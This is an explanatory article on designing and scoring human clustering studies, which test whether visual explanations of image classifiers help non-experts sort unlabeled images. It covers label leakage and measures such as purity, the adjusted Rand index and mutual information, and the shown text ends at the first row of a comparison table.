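# Human clustering studies: testing whether visual explanations help non-experts separate unlabeled images

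## What a human clustering study asks of its participants

In a human clustering study, people sort unlabeled images into groups, and researchers compare those groups with the classes that an image-recognition model assigned to the same images. Participants do part of the sorting with visual explanations, which are images or overlays intended to show what the model relied on, and part without. If their groups match the model's classes more closely with the explanations, the explanations probably made some difference between the images easier to see. The participants are non-experts, which here means only that they do not know the classes in question, so a programmer who does not know butterfly species counts as a non-expert when sorting butterfly images.

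A trial could go like this. Twelve photographs of orange-and-black butterflies appear on a screen. Some show monarchs and some show viceroys, two species that Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, describe as notoriously difficult to tell apart. The photographs carry no names, and the instruction is to make two groups. Working from the photographs alone, a participant may sort by the flower in the background, the angle of the wings or the shade of orange, since nothing rules these out. Then a heatmap appears beside each photograph, an overlay marking the regions that most affected the model's output, and the participant sorts again. Suppose the bright patch keeps landing on the hind wing. Someone who looks there twelve times may notice that a dark line crosses some of the hind wings and not others. Viceroys have that line and monarchs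 lack it. (A real study would vary the order, or give the two conditions to different people, because practice alone can improve a second attempt.)

Human clustering studies are rare. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps and classed only two as image clustering, both from a single 2021 publication. Most of the evidence about visual explanations comes from other tasks, and how well it applies to sorting images depends on what those tasks were.

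### The classifier and its explanations

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Developers train it on images whose classes they already know. The class with the highest score is the classifier's prediction, and it can be wrong. If f(x) is the prediction for image x, then images x and y belong in the same group whenever f(x) = f(y). This rule puts each of the twelve butterflies in exactly one group. The resulting division is the reference partition, against which researchers score people's groups. They can also build a reference partition from the true species.

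Heatmaps are the most common explanation. Grad-CAM, used in 57.4% of the studies in Müller's review, takes the feature maps from a late layer of the network, weights each by how strongly the class score responds to it, and lays the sum over the photograph as a heatmap.

A counterfactual image is a version of a photograph edited so that the model assigns it to another class. To make one, Chiquier and colleagues turn the photograph into a list of numbers c and compute ĉ = c + ωΔc, where Δc is the difference between the average lists for the two classes and ω sets the strength of the edit. An image generator then redraws the photograph from ĉ. A monarch butterfly edited this way keeps its general appearance but gains a line across the wing.

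Prototypes are small patches of training images that a model has learned to treat as typical of a class. *HIVE*, by Kim, Meister and colleagues, tested four explanation methods on people, including ProtoPNet, which has ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species. ProtoPNet compares regions of a new photograph with these patches and predicts the class with the highest weighted sum of similarities. Its explanation is a set of matched pairs, each showing a part of the new bird and the part of a training bird that the model scored as similar. For ProtoTree, a related model that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, *HIVE* found a correlation of only 0.06 between the model's similarity scores and participants' own ratings. This result gives little reason to expect that people will sort images by the similarities such a model computes.

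Concept patches are image crops chosen using a network's internal features. In *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, Qi, Khorram and Li (2017) attached a small second network to a trained bird classifier and compressed one of its layers into five features per species, few enough for a person to inspect but enough to reproduce the classifier's score almost exactly. Each feature has its own heatmap, and cropping the bright regions from many photographs gives a set of patches for that feature. For the European goldfinch, one feature corresponded to golden feathers and another to the red forehead. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), annotators grouped such highlighted regions into their own visual concepts, and the researchers measured how well those concepts matched the network's features. The match varied across annotators and bird categories. This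 task was already a form of clustering, though people sorted parts of images rather than whole images.

### Why the images have no labels

The practical reason for leaving out the labels is that anyone can then group similar images, without knowing what a viceroy is or learning a list of names.

Class names also let participants pick the right answer without using the explanation, so Kim and colleagues removed them from their tests and used bird species that non-experts find hard to separate. Their participants chose among several explained predictions. With neither names nor explanations, participants would have had no relevant information, so Kim and colleagues compared their results with random guessing. The clustering study has a real no-explanation baseline, because participants can sort the same butterfly images without the heatmaps.

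Unlabeled images therefore test whether an explanation makes a distinction visible, which is a fairly demanding standard for a heatmap. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that heatmaps show where the decisive evidence is but not what about that region matters. For example, according to *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak share an identical set of most likely attributes in a standard dataset, and differ in that the grosbeak has a bigger, heavier beak. A heatmap highlighting the beak directs attention to the right place, but the participant still has to notice that some beaks are heavier than others across photographs taken from different distances. A counterfactual image could show the beak growing, so it might well be the better aid for this pair.

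The images also have to be hard enough to sort. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Li, 2021) describes two experiments in which the group that developed the concept features tested them on people. One used four categories of breast cancer cells, which the researchers expected to be too hard for anyone without training in molecular biology. After a short learning period, the participants did almost as well as the network, and the explanations did not help. Separating five types of similar-looking gulls was difficult, and accuracy rose from 56% to 72% with the explanations. These are probably the two experiments that Müller classified as clustering, and the gull result is encouraging. But Li mentions the learning period and describes the work as a prediction task, so the participants may have had more guidance than people sorting images with no information about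 the classes.

In a much larger experiment, *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (2020) showed people ten images from an unnamed group and asked them to judge two more images against it. When the groups followed the true labels of ordinary object photographs, people agreed with those labels 99.0% of the time. People can evidently learn an unnamed everyday category from ten examples. A clustering study gives participants neither names nor examples, and its categories are unfamiliar.

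### Other things researchers ask people to do

Much of the literature asks people to predict the model's output. Colin and colleagues ran the most careful version, with 1,150 participants. Participants studied images with the model's predictions, and some also saw heatmaps. They then guessed the model's predictions on new images, without heatmaps. The score was the accuracy of people trained with explanations divided by the accuracy of people trained without them, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. This task can show whether someone has learned a rule that carries over to new cases, including the model's mistakes, which sorting a fixed set of images cannot show unless the researchers add a second set. But Colin's participants saw the model's prediction for every training image, so even those without heatmaps knew which images belonged together, whereas participants in a clustering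 study have to work that out themselves.

Explanations can also make such guesses less accurate. *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020) asked people to infer the wrong label a classifier had given to an image. They were right 73% of the time without explanations and 63% of the time with them.

In other studies, participants judge whether the model is right. In the agreement task of Kim and colleagues, a participant sees one prediction with its explanation and says how confident they are in it. In the distinction task, the participant sees four predictions, each with an explanation, and picks the correct one. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) adapted both tasks for a pilot with 33 people. The tasks suit situations in which somebody has to decide whether to accept a model's answer, and they can expose a tendency to accept it whether or not it is right. With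 Grad-CAM heatmaps on bird photographs, participants accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions but also 67.2% of the incorrect ones. A clustering study shows participants no predictions, so it cannot measure this tendency, but its scores cannot be inflated by it either.

Some studies ask participants for preference ratings. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) showed people heatmaps from four methods and asked, "Which heatmap provides the clearest and most accurate explanation?" The answers can help in building something people will want to use, and a sorting task can't provide them. People do seem to want explanations. In the studies by Kim and colleagues, participants would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it was, on average, at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk job and 10.9 points for a high-risk one. But preference is weak evidence of understanding.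 Li reports that in many of the group's studies, simple heatmaps raised people's trust but left their ability to predict the network unchanged or even lowered it. Müller excluded preference ratings from the review.

Clustering records the distinction participants drew, whereas a wrong guess about a model's output reveals little about why it was wrong. For example, if a participant sorts butterflies into two groups that differ in background foliage, the groups show that the participant was attending to the foliage. Because nobody tells participants where the boundary lies, a closer match with the model has to come from something they saw. That may be the overlay rather than the butterfly, for instance if the heatmaps for one class are always redder. This problem is called label leakage, and a study has to guard against it.

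### Two questions in one score

A closer match with the model's groups means that people have come to divide the images as the model does. Testing whether they have also learned to tell the species apart requires comparing their groups with a different reference partition.

Suppose that, in the example of twelve butterflies with six of each species, the classifier mistakes one monarch for a viceroy, so its groups contain five and seven photographs. A participant who separates the species perfectly agrees with the classifier on eleven of the twelve images, and one who reproduces the classifier's groups perfectly is right about the species of eleven. In practice, no one could distinguish these two participants by their scores. If the classifier makes four mistakes, the scores differ enough to distinguish them, since each participant gets twelve on one reference, either the species labels or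 the classifier's groups, and eight on the other. Li makes a related complaint about user studies in general, that people and well-trained networks are both often right, so their answers can coincide even when the explanation played no part.

The two questions can have opposite answers. Colin and colleagues used a classifier that separated huskies from wolves by the background, snow or grass, and made little use of the animal itself. A participant who followed accurate heatmaps and sorted the photographs by snow would have understood this classifier very well and learned nothing about wolves. To avoid mistaking people's knowledge of dogs for knowledge of the model, Colin and colleagues showed equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions. Chiquier and colleagues, by contrast, computed the direction of their butterfly edits from photographs labeled with the true species, and they tested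 people on the true species too. Good results in their study mean that people learned about butterflies, but they aren't evidence that anyone understood a particular classifier.

*Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022) asked 149 people to predict the classifier's label for 60 images each, give a reason and a confidence rating for each prediction, and say which label they would choose themselves. A clustering study can make a similar comparison without extra work for the participants by scoring their groups twice, once against the classifier's labels and once against the true labels, provided that the images include enough cases where the classifier is wrong.

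Müller's review suggests that the choice of question changes the result. Heatmaps usually helped with tasks about the model only when the model was wrong, and with tasks about the image only when the model was right. This makes sense because people can often guess a correct prediction just by recognizing the object, so a heatmap is more useful for predicting the model's mistakes. Someone trying to identify the object gains little from seeing the evidence for a wrong answer highlighted. The pattern may not hold for every kind of explanation. *Best of both worlds* (2021) reports a study of concept-based explanations in which people said whether they would label an image as a zebra and, separately, what they thought the model would answer. Those who saw explanations of single images together with explanations of the whole class predicted the model's correct answers with 84% accuracy, against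 66% in each of the two comparison groups. For the model's incorrect answers, their accuracy was 74% against 68%, a difference that could be due to chance.

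## How the test is run, and how explanations can leak the labels

Before recruiting participants, researchers need to find images on which the model's groups differ from the true classes, so they can tell which grouping people have learned. They also need classes that people cannot already separate.

### Choosing the classes and the images

A suitable pair of classes is one that the model can usually tell apart and people usually can't. The model's confusion matrix, a table showing how often it mistakes each class for each of the others, can help identify such pairs. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), each trial paired a photograph's true class with one wrong alternative. If the network had classified the photograph correctly, the alternative was the class it was most likely to confuse with the true one. If the network had misclassified the photograph, the alternative was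 the class it had predicted.

A confusion matrix shows which classes a model often mixes up, but people may not find the same classes hard to tell apart. A small pilot, in which a few people sort the candidate images without explanations, can check this. Li's group found out only during the experiment that its images of breast cancer cells were too easy to sort.

The cues that separate the classes also matter. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which covers the leaf experiment by Colin and colleagues, reports that they chose two plant families because leaf shape does not separate them. Participants were therefore unlikely to find the answer on their own and had to rely on less obvious features, such as the veins and the leaf margin. Most studies have been less demanding. In Müller's review, 69.1% used images from general collections that lay people classify easily, and only 17.6% used easily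 confused categories such as similar bird species.

The next step is to choose the individual images, including some that the model misclassifies. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* used photographs the network had classified correctly, ordinary photographs it had misclassified, and misclassified photographs from a collection of natural images that tend to fool classifiers. It sampled at random within each class. For a sorting task, it seems reasonable for a quarter to a third of the images to be ones the model misclassifies. If there are fewer, the two reference partitions are nearly identical. If there are many more, the model's groups no longer follow any distinction a person could see, and even a good explanation can't help much.

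As Li points out, participants have limited attention, so researchers can show them only a small part of a dataset, and readers may suspect that the researchers picked the part where their method works. Sampling the images at random, using a rule fixed before any explanations are computed, largely answers this suspicion.

### Recruiting people who do not know the classes

At least 61.8% of the studies in Müller's review used lay people, mostly from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The site lets researchers filter workers by their performance on earlier jobs, but this doesn't guarantee that a worker will look carefully at the images. *TopoMap* (2025) describes an attention check that suits sorting studies well. The researchers hid a trivial task, such as separating copies of a bold handwritten 2 from narrow, tilted 0s, among the real ones. Anyone who is paying attention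 will pass, whatever they know about the subject. A butterfly study could use six copies of one butterfly image and six copies of one beetle image.

Researchers also have to exclude people who know the classes. Asking participants whether they know them is safer after the sorting, because mentioning monarchs and viceroys beforehand reveals what to look for.

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, measured how a lack of expertise affects people's judgments of images by testing the same people as experts in one half of the study and as novices in the other. The 96 participants, all native English speakers living in the US, the UK or Ireland, judged a neural network's readings of handwritten digits. The digits were familiar Arabic numerals in one half and numerals from Kannada, a script of southern India, in the other. Before each half, participants saw a representative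 image of each digit with its name. They then went through 21 readings, 9 of them wrong. Each reading came with three similar training images as an explanation, and participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the reading was correct.

Participants recognized nearly all of the network's correct readings of Arabic numerals and 90% of its correct readings of Kannada numerals. The gap was much larger for the network's mistakes. Participants identified 77% of the mistakes in Arabic numerals but only 43% in Kannada. They rated Kannada mistakes 3.15 on average, close to the middle of the scale, and Arabic mistakes 2.15. They spent about 15 seconds on a mistake in either script, so they don't seem to have compensated for the harder script by looking longer. They rated the explanations of Kannada mistakes no less helpful (3.71 out of 5, compared with 3.49 for Arabic ones).

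Ford and Keane attribute the difference to knowledge of how much a class can vary. Someone who grew up with Arabic numerals knows that a 2 can have a loop at the bottom and still be a 2, while an 8 needs a closed upper loop. A novice to Kannada numerals cannot tell a harmless flourish from a different digit. In a clustering study, the same ignorance would probably lead people to split one species in two over a harmless variation, or to merge two species because the difference between them looked harmless.

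The study is less informative about explanations. Everyone saw the three similar images, so there is no baseline to show whether the images helped. Participants also judged named answers instead of forming groups. But the method is worth copying. A clustering study could include one set of familiar images to check whether someone who fails on the butterflies can do the task at all.

### Groups, conditions and answers

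The instructions can fix the number of groups or leave it open. Telling participants to make two groups reveals how many classes there are, but it makes their results easy to compare. If the number is open, people can show that they see three kinds of butterfly, or only one, and an explanation might change that number. Leaving it open also complicates the scoring, because someone who puts every photograph in its own group gets perfect cluster purity. Fixing the number is probably better for the main comparison, and an open-ended sort can be added to it.

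In *TopoMap*, researchers showed people 15 examples from each of two clusters and asked them to assign 20 new images, 10 from each. This makes the task easier to explain and score, but it is closer to classification than to clustering because participants don't have to discover the distinction themselves.

A convenient interface lets participants group the photographs by clicking a color for each one. The instructions should say that the colors are arbitrary, or participants may choose orange for the more orange butterflies, or red for the photographs with the reddest heatmaps.

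Researchers then decide who sees explanations. In a within-participants design, everyone sorts both with and without them, so differences in eyesight or patience cancel out. But a person who has noticed the line on the viceroy's hind wing can't forget it. A between-participants design avoids this problem by using different people for each condition, but it requires more people. Müller found that 22.1% of studies used a within-participants design, 22.1% used a between-participants design, and 47.6% used a mixture.

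*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) used a mixed design that would transfer well to clustering studies. Its 90 participants, split into six groups, predicted whether a system that answers questions about images would be right. A control group never saw explanations, and the other groups alternated between blocks of trials with and without them. Everyone began with two practice trials that did not count. If the explanation groups in a clustering study did better than the control group even in blocks without explanations, they would have learned something that lasted. Some experiments in which heatmaps seemed to help used random guessing as the comparison, which Müller regards as a weak substitute for such a control group.

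Counterbalancing controls for one set of images being easier than the other. Suppose sets A and B each contain twelve butterflies. A quarter of the participants sort A with heatmaps and then B without, and another quarter sort A without and then B with. The other two quarters do the same but start with B. Each set then appears equally often in each condition and in each position. People can still apply what they discover in the first set to the second. Using a different pair of species in each set mostly prevents this, but the sets may then differ more in difficulty, which takes more participants to average out.

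The main data are the groups. Participants should also write a short reason for each group, but only after they finish sorting, so that the question doesn't change how they sort. Two people could form identical groups for very different reasons, such as "dark line across the back wing" and "more red". Participants can also rate their confidence in each image or each group. The difficulty question in *TopoMap* is a useful model because it defined difficulty, on a scale from 1 to 5, as how arbitrary the choices were, which is close to asking people how much they guessed. Sorting time is easy to record and can reveal a drawback that accuracy doesn't measure, since Müller found several studies in which heatmaps slowed people down.

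### The closest published study

Searches for this reference found no published study in which people sort unlabeled images with and without explanations and researchers score the groups by their purity against the model's predictions, though one may exist.

The closest study is by Qi and colleagues, who published a journal version of their work on concept features in 2021. According to Müller, participants had to cluster images of highly similar birds, and standard heatmaps did not enable them to group the birds as the model did. Li, a member of the same team, reports that participants improved on gulls when they used the team's own concept visualizations. Together, these accounts suggest that breaking the model's evidence into several features helped, while a single heatmap per photograph did not. Neither Müller nor Li gives purity scores or mentions a further test without the explanations,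 so the gain could reflect better perception of gulls or come partly from properties of the visualizations themselves.

### How an overlay gives the label away

To draw a heatmap for a photograph x, the program needs a class to explain, normally the model's prediction f(x). The overlay is therefore E(x, f(x)), where E is the explanation method. The researchers hide the predicted label from participants, but the overlay they show is partly computed from that label.

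Suppose the heatmaps for monarchs tend to be broad patches covering both wings, while those for viceroys tend to be small spots. A participant who knows nothing about butterflies sees twelve photographs with heatmaps and sorts them into two groups by the size of the highlighted areas. These groups match the model's predictions almost perfectly. The same participant would have to guess if given twelve new photographs without heatmaps. The explanations have raised the score through label leakage, and the participant has learned nothing about the images.

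*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) gives the extreme example of a hypothetical bird detector whose explanation always highlights the upper half of the image if the model detects a bird and the lower half if it doesn't. Anyone who spots the pattern can report the model's output every time, even though the highlighting reveals nothing about how the model finds birds.

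Even an accurate explanation can leak the labels. If the model recognizes monarchs by the front wing and viceroys by the hind wing, accurate heatmaps will highlight different places for the two species, and people can sort the images by the position of the bright patch without looking at what is underneath. Putting all the heatmaps on the same color scale removes some cues, such as overall brightness, but the position cue can't be removed without also removing the information the heatmap is meant to convey.

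Other kinds of explanation can leak even more. ProtoPNet has only ten patches for each bird species, so two photographs with the same predicted species may come with the same patch, and a participant can group them by matching patches. Counterfactual images leak the label through the direction of the edit. If some butterflies gain a line and others lose one, a participant can sort them by that change. This leak is less serious, because a participant who uses it has at least noticed the line.

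The model's mistakes don't expose leakage. If the model misclassifies a monarch as a viceroy, its overlay will probably look like a viceroy's overlay. A participant who sorts by overlays will then repeat the mistake, and so will one who understands which features the model uses.

### Checking for leakage

The most direct check is to show some participants only the explanations, for example heatmaps on a blank background, and ask them to sort those. If they match the model's groups as well as people who also see the photographs, the photographs weren't needed. If they do no better than chance, the appearance of the overlays alone can't explain a good result in the main condition. A result in between is harder to interpret, partly because some heatmaps are detailed enough to trace the animal's outline, which shows people something of the image even without the photograph. A high score shows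 only that people could have used the overlays as labels, and the written reasons help establish whether they did.

A placebo explanation controls for the possibility that people look longer or try harder when a photograph has a colorful overlay, whatever the overlay shows. *Sparks of Explainability* describes a control condition included for this reason. One way to make a placebo is to give each photograph a heatmap from another photograph, chosen at random from all the classes because a heatmap from the same class would still leak the label. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) included randomly generated explanations in an experiment on guessing people's ages. Neither these nor the real heatmaps significantly changed accuracy.

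However, a placebo cannot rule out leakage, because it carries no information about the label and real heatmaps could beat it simply by leaking the label. A better comparison would be an overlay that reveals the label but highlights irrelevant places, such as random striped patches for one class and random dotted patches for the other. If these overlays produced scores as high as the real heatmaps did, the scores would be little evidence that the heatmaps explain anything.

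Researchers can also test explanations at several levels of accuracy. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct and asked them to classify time series (sequences of measurements). The series were artificial so that neither prior knowledge nor visual intuition could help. In a clustering study, scores that fell steadily as the heatmaps became less accurate would be stronger evidence than a single difference between real and placebo heatmaps. However, leaked labels would also become less reliable as accuracy fell, so they could produce the same decline.

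The most convincing check for leakage is to have participants sort one set of butterflies with heatmaps, then sort new photographs of the same species without them. With no overlays to match, any advantage over people who practiced on the same photographs without heatmaps has to come from something participants learned about the images. In the experiments that *Sparks of Explainability* covers, participants had three training sessions of five images each, with a short test after each session. The tests left out explanations partly because of the risk of leakage. This method measures learning and memory, so it can miss a heatmap that helps only while it is on the screen. A study should therefore report scores both with and without heatmaps.

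### Explanations while learning, or throughout

Im and colleagues compared the two arrangements directly. Their 43 participants had some experience of machine learning, and the images showed street scenes with or without familiar objects (buses and trains). In two tasks, participants answered questions about models rather than sorting the images.

In the first task, participants saw 32 example images with the predictions of two models that were both supposed to detect buses and trains. One model was trained on correctly labeled images, and the other on images in which cars, vans and trucks were labeled positive, so it detected the wrong vehicles. For each of 12 new images, participants said which model was more likely to be right. They also answered three questions about which model to use at a station. In the second task, they saw 32 pairs of images, one normal and one partly blurred, with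 a single model's predictions for both. For 12 new pairs, they said whether the blur would change the prediction.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of seven settings. One group saw no explanations. The other six saw either heatmaps from one of two common methods, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, or a synthetic "oracle" explanation. Each type of explanation appeared either with the examples only or with the test questions as well.

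Im and colleagues designed the oracle to leak the labels. In the first task, it highlighted a vehicle (or a rectangular area, if there was no vehicle) when a model detected a bus or train, and some other object when it didn't. If both models gave the same answer, the oracle gave the more confident one a brighter highlight. According to the researchers, the difference between the two highlights always indicated the correct answer. In the second task, the oracle highlighted a vehicle or a rectangle for positive predictions and scattered its highlights at random for negative ones. This was a strong hint but did not reveal the answer to every question.

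| Explanations shown | Accuracy, choosing between models | Accuracy, predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without explanations was statistically significant. Because there were six comparisons per task, the researchers required a p-value below 0.0083. The closest result was the drop to 48.9% with SmoothGrad throughout, which had a p-value of 0.010. After one exclusion, each group had only five to seven people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Its margins of error, about 10 percentage points either way, are probably too small, because their widths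 match a calculation that treats every answer as independent, even though each person gave 12 or 15 answers.

Surprisingly, though, people with the answer in front of them were right only 75.6% of the time. Leaked information evidently doesn't help unless people work out how to read it, and the participants interpreted the oracle in widely different ways. One, who had seen it only with the examples, thought a model was looking for "long horizontal smears." This is only mildly reassuring for clustering studies, because Im and colleagues asked about one image at a time. A sorting task puts all the overlays on one screen and asks people to find similarities among them, which is nearly ideal for discovering a pattern in the overlays.

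The written answers suggest that people worked differently under the two arrangements. Among those who saw real or oracle explanations only with the examples, 38.9% mentioned comparing a new image with similar examples. Among those who had explanations throughout, 5.55% did, and some described only how they read the explanation for each image. Explanations also affected what people noticed about the models. Five of the twelve people with the oracle mentioned that one model reacted to cars, compared with one of the six without explanations. In the blur task, people without explanations noticed more. Five of the six saw that blurring never turned a negative prediction into a positive one, compared with three of the 24 with ordinary heatmaps. One participant with Grad-CAM heatmaps concluded instead that the model "looks for streaks of similar colour that form a pattern."

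## Scoring people's groups against the model's predictions

A participant's groups have no names, so researchers can't count correct labels. A score can depend only on which images the participant put together. The common measures all start from a table with a row for each of the participant's groups and a column for each class in the reference partition. Each cell holds the number of images in both that group and that class.

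Cluster purity is the easiest measure to compute from this table. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering*, a page from a textbook on information retrieval, describes two steps: assign each group to its most frequent class, then divide the number of images that fit this assignment by the total. In symbols,

purity = (1/N) Σₖ maxⱼ nₖⱼ

where N is the number of images and nₖⱼ is the number of images in group k that belong to class j.

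Suppose the model predicts class A for six of twelve images and class B for the rest. A participant makes one group of five As and one B, and another of one A and five Bs. The most common class in each group has five images, so the purity is (5 + 5)/12 = 0.83. Strehl (2002), in *External (model-free, semi-supervised) Quality*, interprets purity as the accuracy of a classifier that gives every image the dominant class of its group. Here, that classifier would match the model's predictions for ten of the twelve images.

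The adjusted Rand index of the same two groups is only 0.39. It is based on pairs of images, and there are 66 pairs here. The participant and the model each put 30 pairs together, 15 in each group. Of these, 20 pairs are together in both groupings, ten among the five As and ten among the five Bs. Another 26 pairs are apart in both. The plain Rand index is the share of pairs on which the groupings match, 46/66 or 0.70.

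Random groups would also agree with the model on many pairs. Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, give the usual correction:

adjusted score = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

For groups of these sizes, the expected Rand index is (30/66)² + (36/66)² = 0.504, the chance that both groupings put a pair together plus the chance that both keep it apart. The adjusted value is (0.697 − 0.504)/(1 − 0.504) = 0.39. This means that agreement on pairs was 39% of the way from the random average to a perfect match, not that the participant got 39% of anything right.

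### What guessing scores

Purity has a higher chance level than most readers would expect. There are 924 ways to choose six of the twelve images for the first group. The number of ways that put exactly k As in it is the square of the number of ways to choose k things from six, because the participant picks k of the six As and leaves out k of the six Bs. This gives the full distribution for someone who sorts at random into two groups of six:

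| Largest class in each group | Ways to sort | Purity | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 400 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 4 of 6 | 450 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 5 of 6 | 72 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| 6 of 6 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average purity over the 924 sorts is 0.61 rather than 0.50 because purity takes the larger count in each group. A random sort that happens to lean either way gets credit for it, and no sort can score below 0.50. Stanford NLP's remark that bad clusterings have purity close to 0 applies only when there are many classes. The adjusted Rand index averages exactly zero over the same sorts. A purity of 0.67, which might look like modest success, corresponds to an adjusted Rand index of 0.02.

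A guesser reaches 0.83 or more in 74 of the 924 sorts, or 8% of the time, so one participant's score in that range is weak evidence that they did better than guessing. Using more images makes such scores much less likely by chance. With 24 images in two groups of twelve, the chance of reaching 0.83 by guessing drops to 0.3%, although average purity under guessing falls only to 0.58.

These figures assume that the participant had to make equal groups. If the instructions ask for two groups of any size, a guesser might as well toss a coin for each image. Average purity is still 0.61, but the chance of reaching 0.83 falls to about 4%. For reasons like this, Gates and Ahn argue that researchers should justify their model of random sorting. They say the usual model, which fixes both the number and the sizes of the groups, often doesn't match how people or programs made them. They also recommend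 holding the reference grouping fixed and randomizing only the other one. The choice of random model makes little difference to the adjusted Rand index for the twelve images, which is 0.39 if the random sorts have two groups, either of six or of any size, and 0.35 if they can have any number of groups.

### Why more groups mean higher purity

Splitting a group never lowers purity. Purity counts the images in each group's largest class, and the two new groups together still contain every image of the original group's largest class, so their combined count is at least as high as before. If the participant moves the stray B from the first group into its own group, purity rises from 10/12 to 11/12. Purity is 1 when every image is in its own group.

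Even when images are sorted at random, average purity rises with the number of groups, from 0.50 for a single group of twelve to 0.61 for two groups of six, 0.65 for three groups of four and 0.73 for four groups of three. This could easily distort a comparison between conditions. If varied-looking heatmaps lead people to make four groups instead of two, purity will probably go up even if nobody understands the heatmaps.

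The inflation is sometimes harmless, as in *Anomaly Clustering* (Sohn, Yoon and colleagues, 2021), which used programs to group photographs of defective products that differ only in small details. Someone would then name the type of defect for each group, so extra groups add work but cause no errors. At 95% purity on photographs of objects, the best method needed 53% fewer labels than naming every image separately, while a simple baseline needed 23% fewer. In a human clustering study, though, a participant who makes extra groups may have failed to see what the images have in common.

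Fixing the number of groups removes this inflation, but a finer division isn't always a mistake. In *Unsupervised Image Generation with Infinite Generative Adversarial Networks*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2021) used a program that could form up to 20 groups of clothing images. They counted only the ten largest, to match the dataset's ten classes, and purity was 0.64. They attribute the low score mainly to ambiguous class labels. For example, the program separated bags with handles from bags without, but all of them are labeled as bags in the dataset. A participant who separates monarchs with open wings from monarchs with closed wings has also seen a real difference.

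Fixing the number of groups doesn't help with unequal classes. Suppose the model predicts "monarch" for nine images and "viceroy" for three. A participant who makes one group of five predicted monarchs and one viceroy, and another of four monarchs and two viceroys, gets a purity of 9/12 = 0.75. Putting all twelve images in one group gives the same score. Monarchs are the majority in both of the participant's groups, so the score doesn't depend on how the viceroys are split between them.

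### Other measures of agreement

A permutation baseline corrects purity for chance. Researchers keep the participant's groups as they are, shuffle the model's predictions among the images and recompute the purity, usually thousands of times. The average is the purity expected from random groups of the same sizes. If it is 0.61, Gates and Ahn's formula adjusts the purity of 0.83 to (0.83 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or about 0.56. The adjusted score counts only improvement over random grouping, so a participant gains nothing just by making more groups.

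The adjusted Rand index includes this kind of correction. Splitting a class lowers the score, as does grouping different classes together. Because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of a group's size, large classes dominate the result. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015) recommends the index when the reference has large classes of equal size, and adjusted mutual information when the reference is unbalanced and has some small classes.

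Mutual information measures how much knowing an image's group reduces your uncertainty about its class. With six As and six Bs, you start with one bit of uncertainty about a random image's class. Knowing that the image is in a group of five As and one B, or in the other group of one A and five Bs, leaves 0.65 bits, so the mutual information is 0.35 bits. Normalized mutual information divides this by the average of the groups' entropy and the classes' entropy, where entropy is the average number of bits needed to identify an image's group or class. Both entropies are one bit here, so the normalized score is also 0.35.

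According to Stanford NLP, this division fixes the problem of too many groups, because the entropy of the participant's grouping rises with the number of groups. With twelve images the fix is too weak, since putting each image in its own group scores 0.44, while a sort that gets ten images right scores 0.35. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, trace the problem to the mutual information itself. If every image is its own group, the table of counts already gives the class of every image, and the usual formula leaves out the information in that table. They propose subtracting that information and then dividing by the entropy of the reference alone, so that the participant's grouping no longer affects the scale. When they compared programs that divide networks into communities, the traditional measures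 wrongly favored programs that found too many communities.

scikit-learn's *Adjustment for chance in clustering performance evaluation*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, warns that normalized mutual information can be well above zero for random groupings of a small number of items. Twelve images are certainly a small number. Sorting them at random into six pairs gives an average of 0.25. Adjusted mutual information subtracts the random average, and it gives 0 for the twelve single images and 0.30 for the sort with ten right.

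Accuracy after the best matching is the easiest measure to explain. Researchers match each group to a different class in whichever way makes the most images correct. With two groups they can try both ways, and for larger numbers the standard Hungarian algorithm finds the best one. Gagolewski (2022), in *Normalised Clustering Accuracy*, contrasts this with purity, which allows several groups to be matched to the same class and may leave another class with none. In the example with nine predicted monarchs and three viceroys, accuracy after matching is 7/12 = 0.58, while purity is 0.75. The drawback of matching is that any group beyond the number of classes counts as entirely wrong, even if it reflects a sensible subdivision.

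Matching doesn't remove the effect of guessing. With two groups of six and two classes of six, it gives the same values as purity, including the chance level of 0.61. Gagolewski proposes a normalized version in which a class spread evenly over the groups scores 0. The participant with ten images right then gets 0.67, but guessers still average 0.22. They average above 0 by design, because Gagolewski wants the worst possible grouping to score 0, and a measure that never goes below 0 cannot also average 0 for random groupings.

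The measures differ most when people can choose how many groups to make. The table below gives the scores for five possible ways to sort the same six As and six Bs.

| Participant's groups | Purity | Adjusted Rand index | Normalized mutual information | Accuracy after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5A + 1B; 1A + 5B | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
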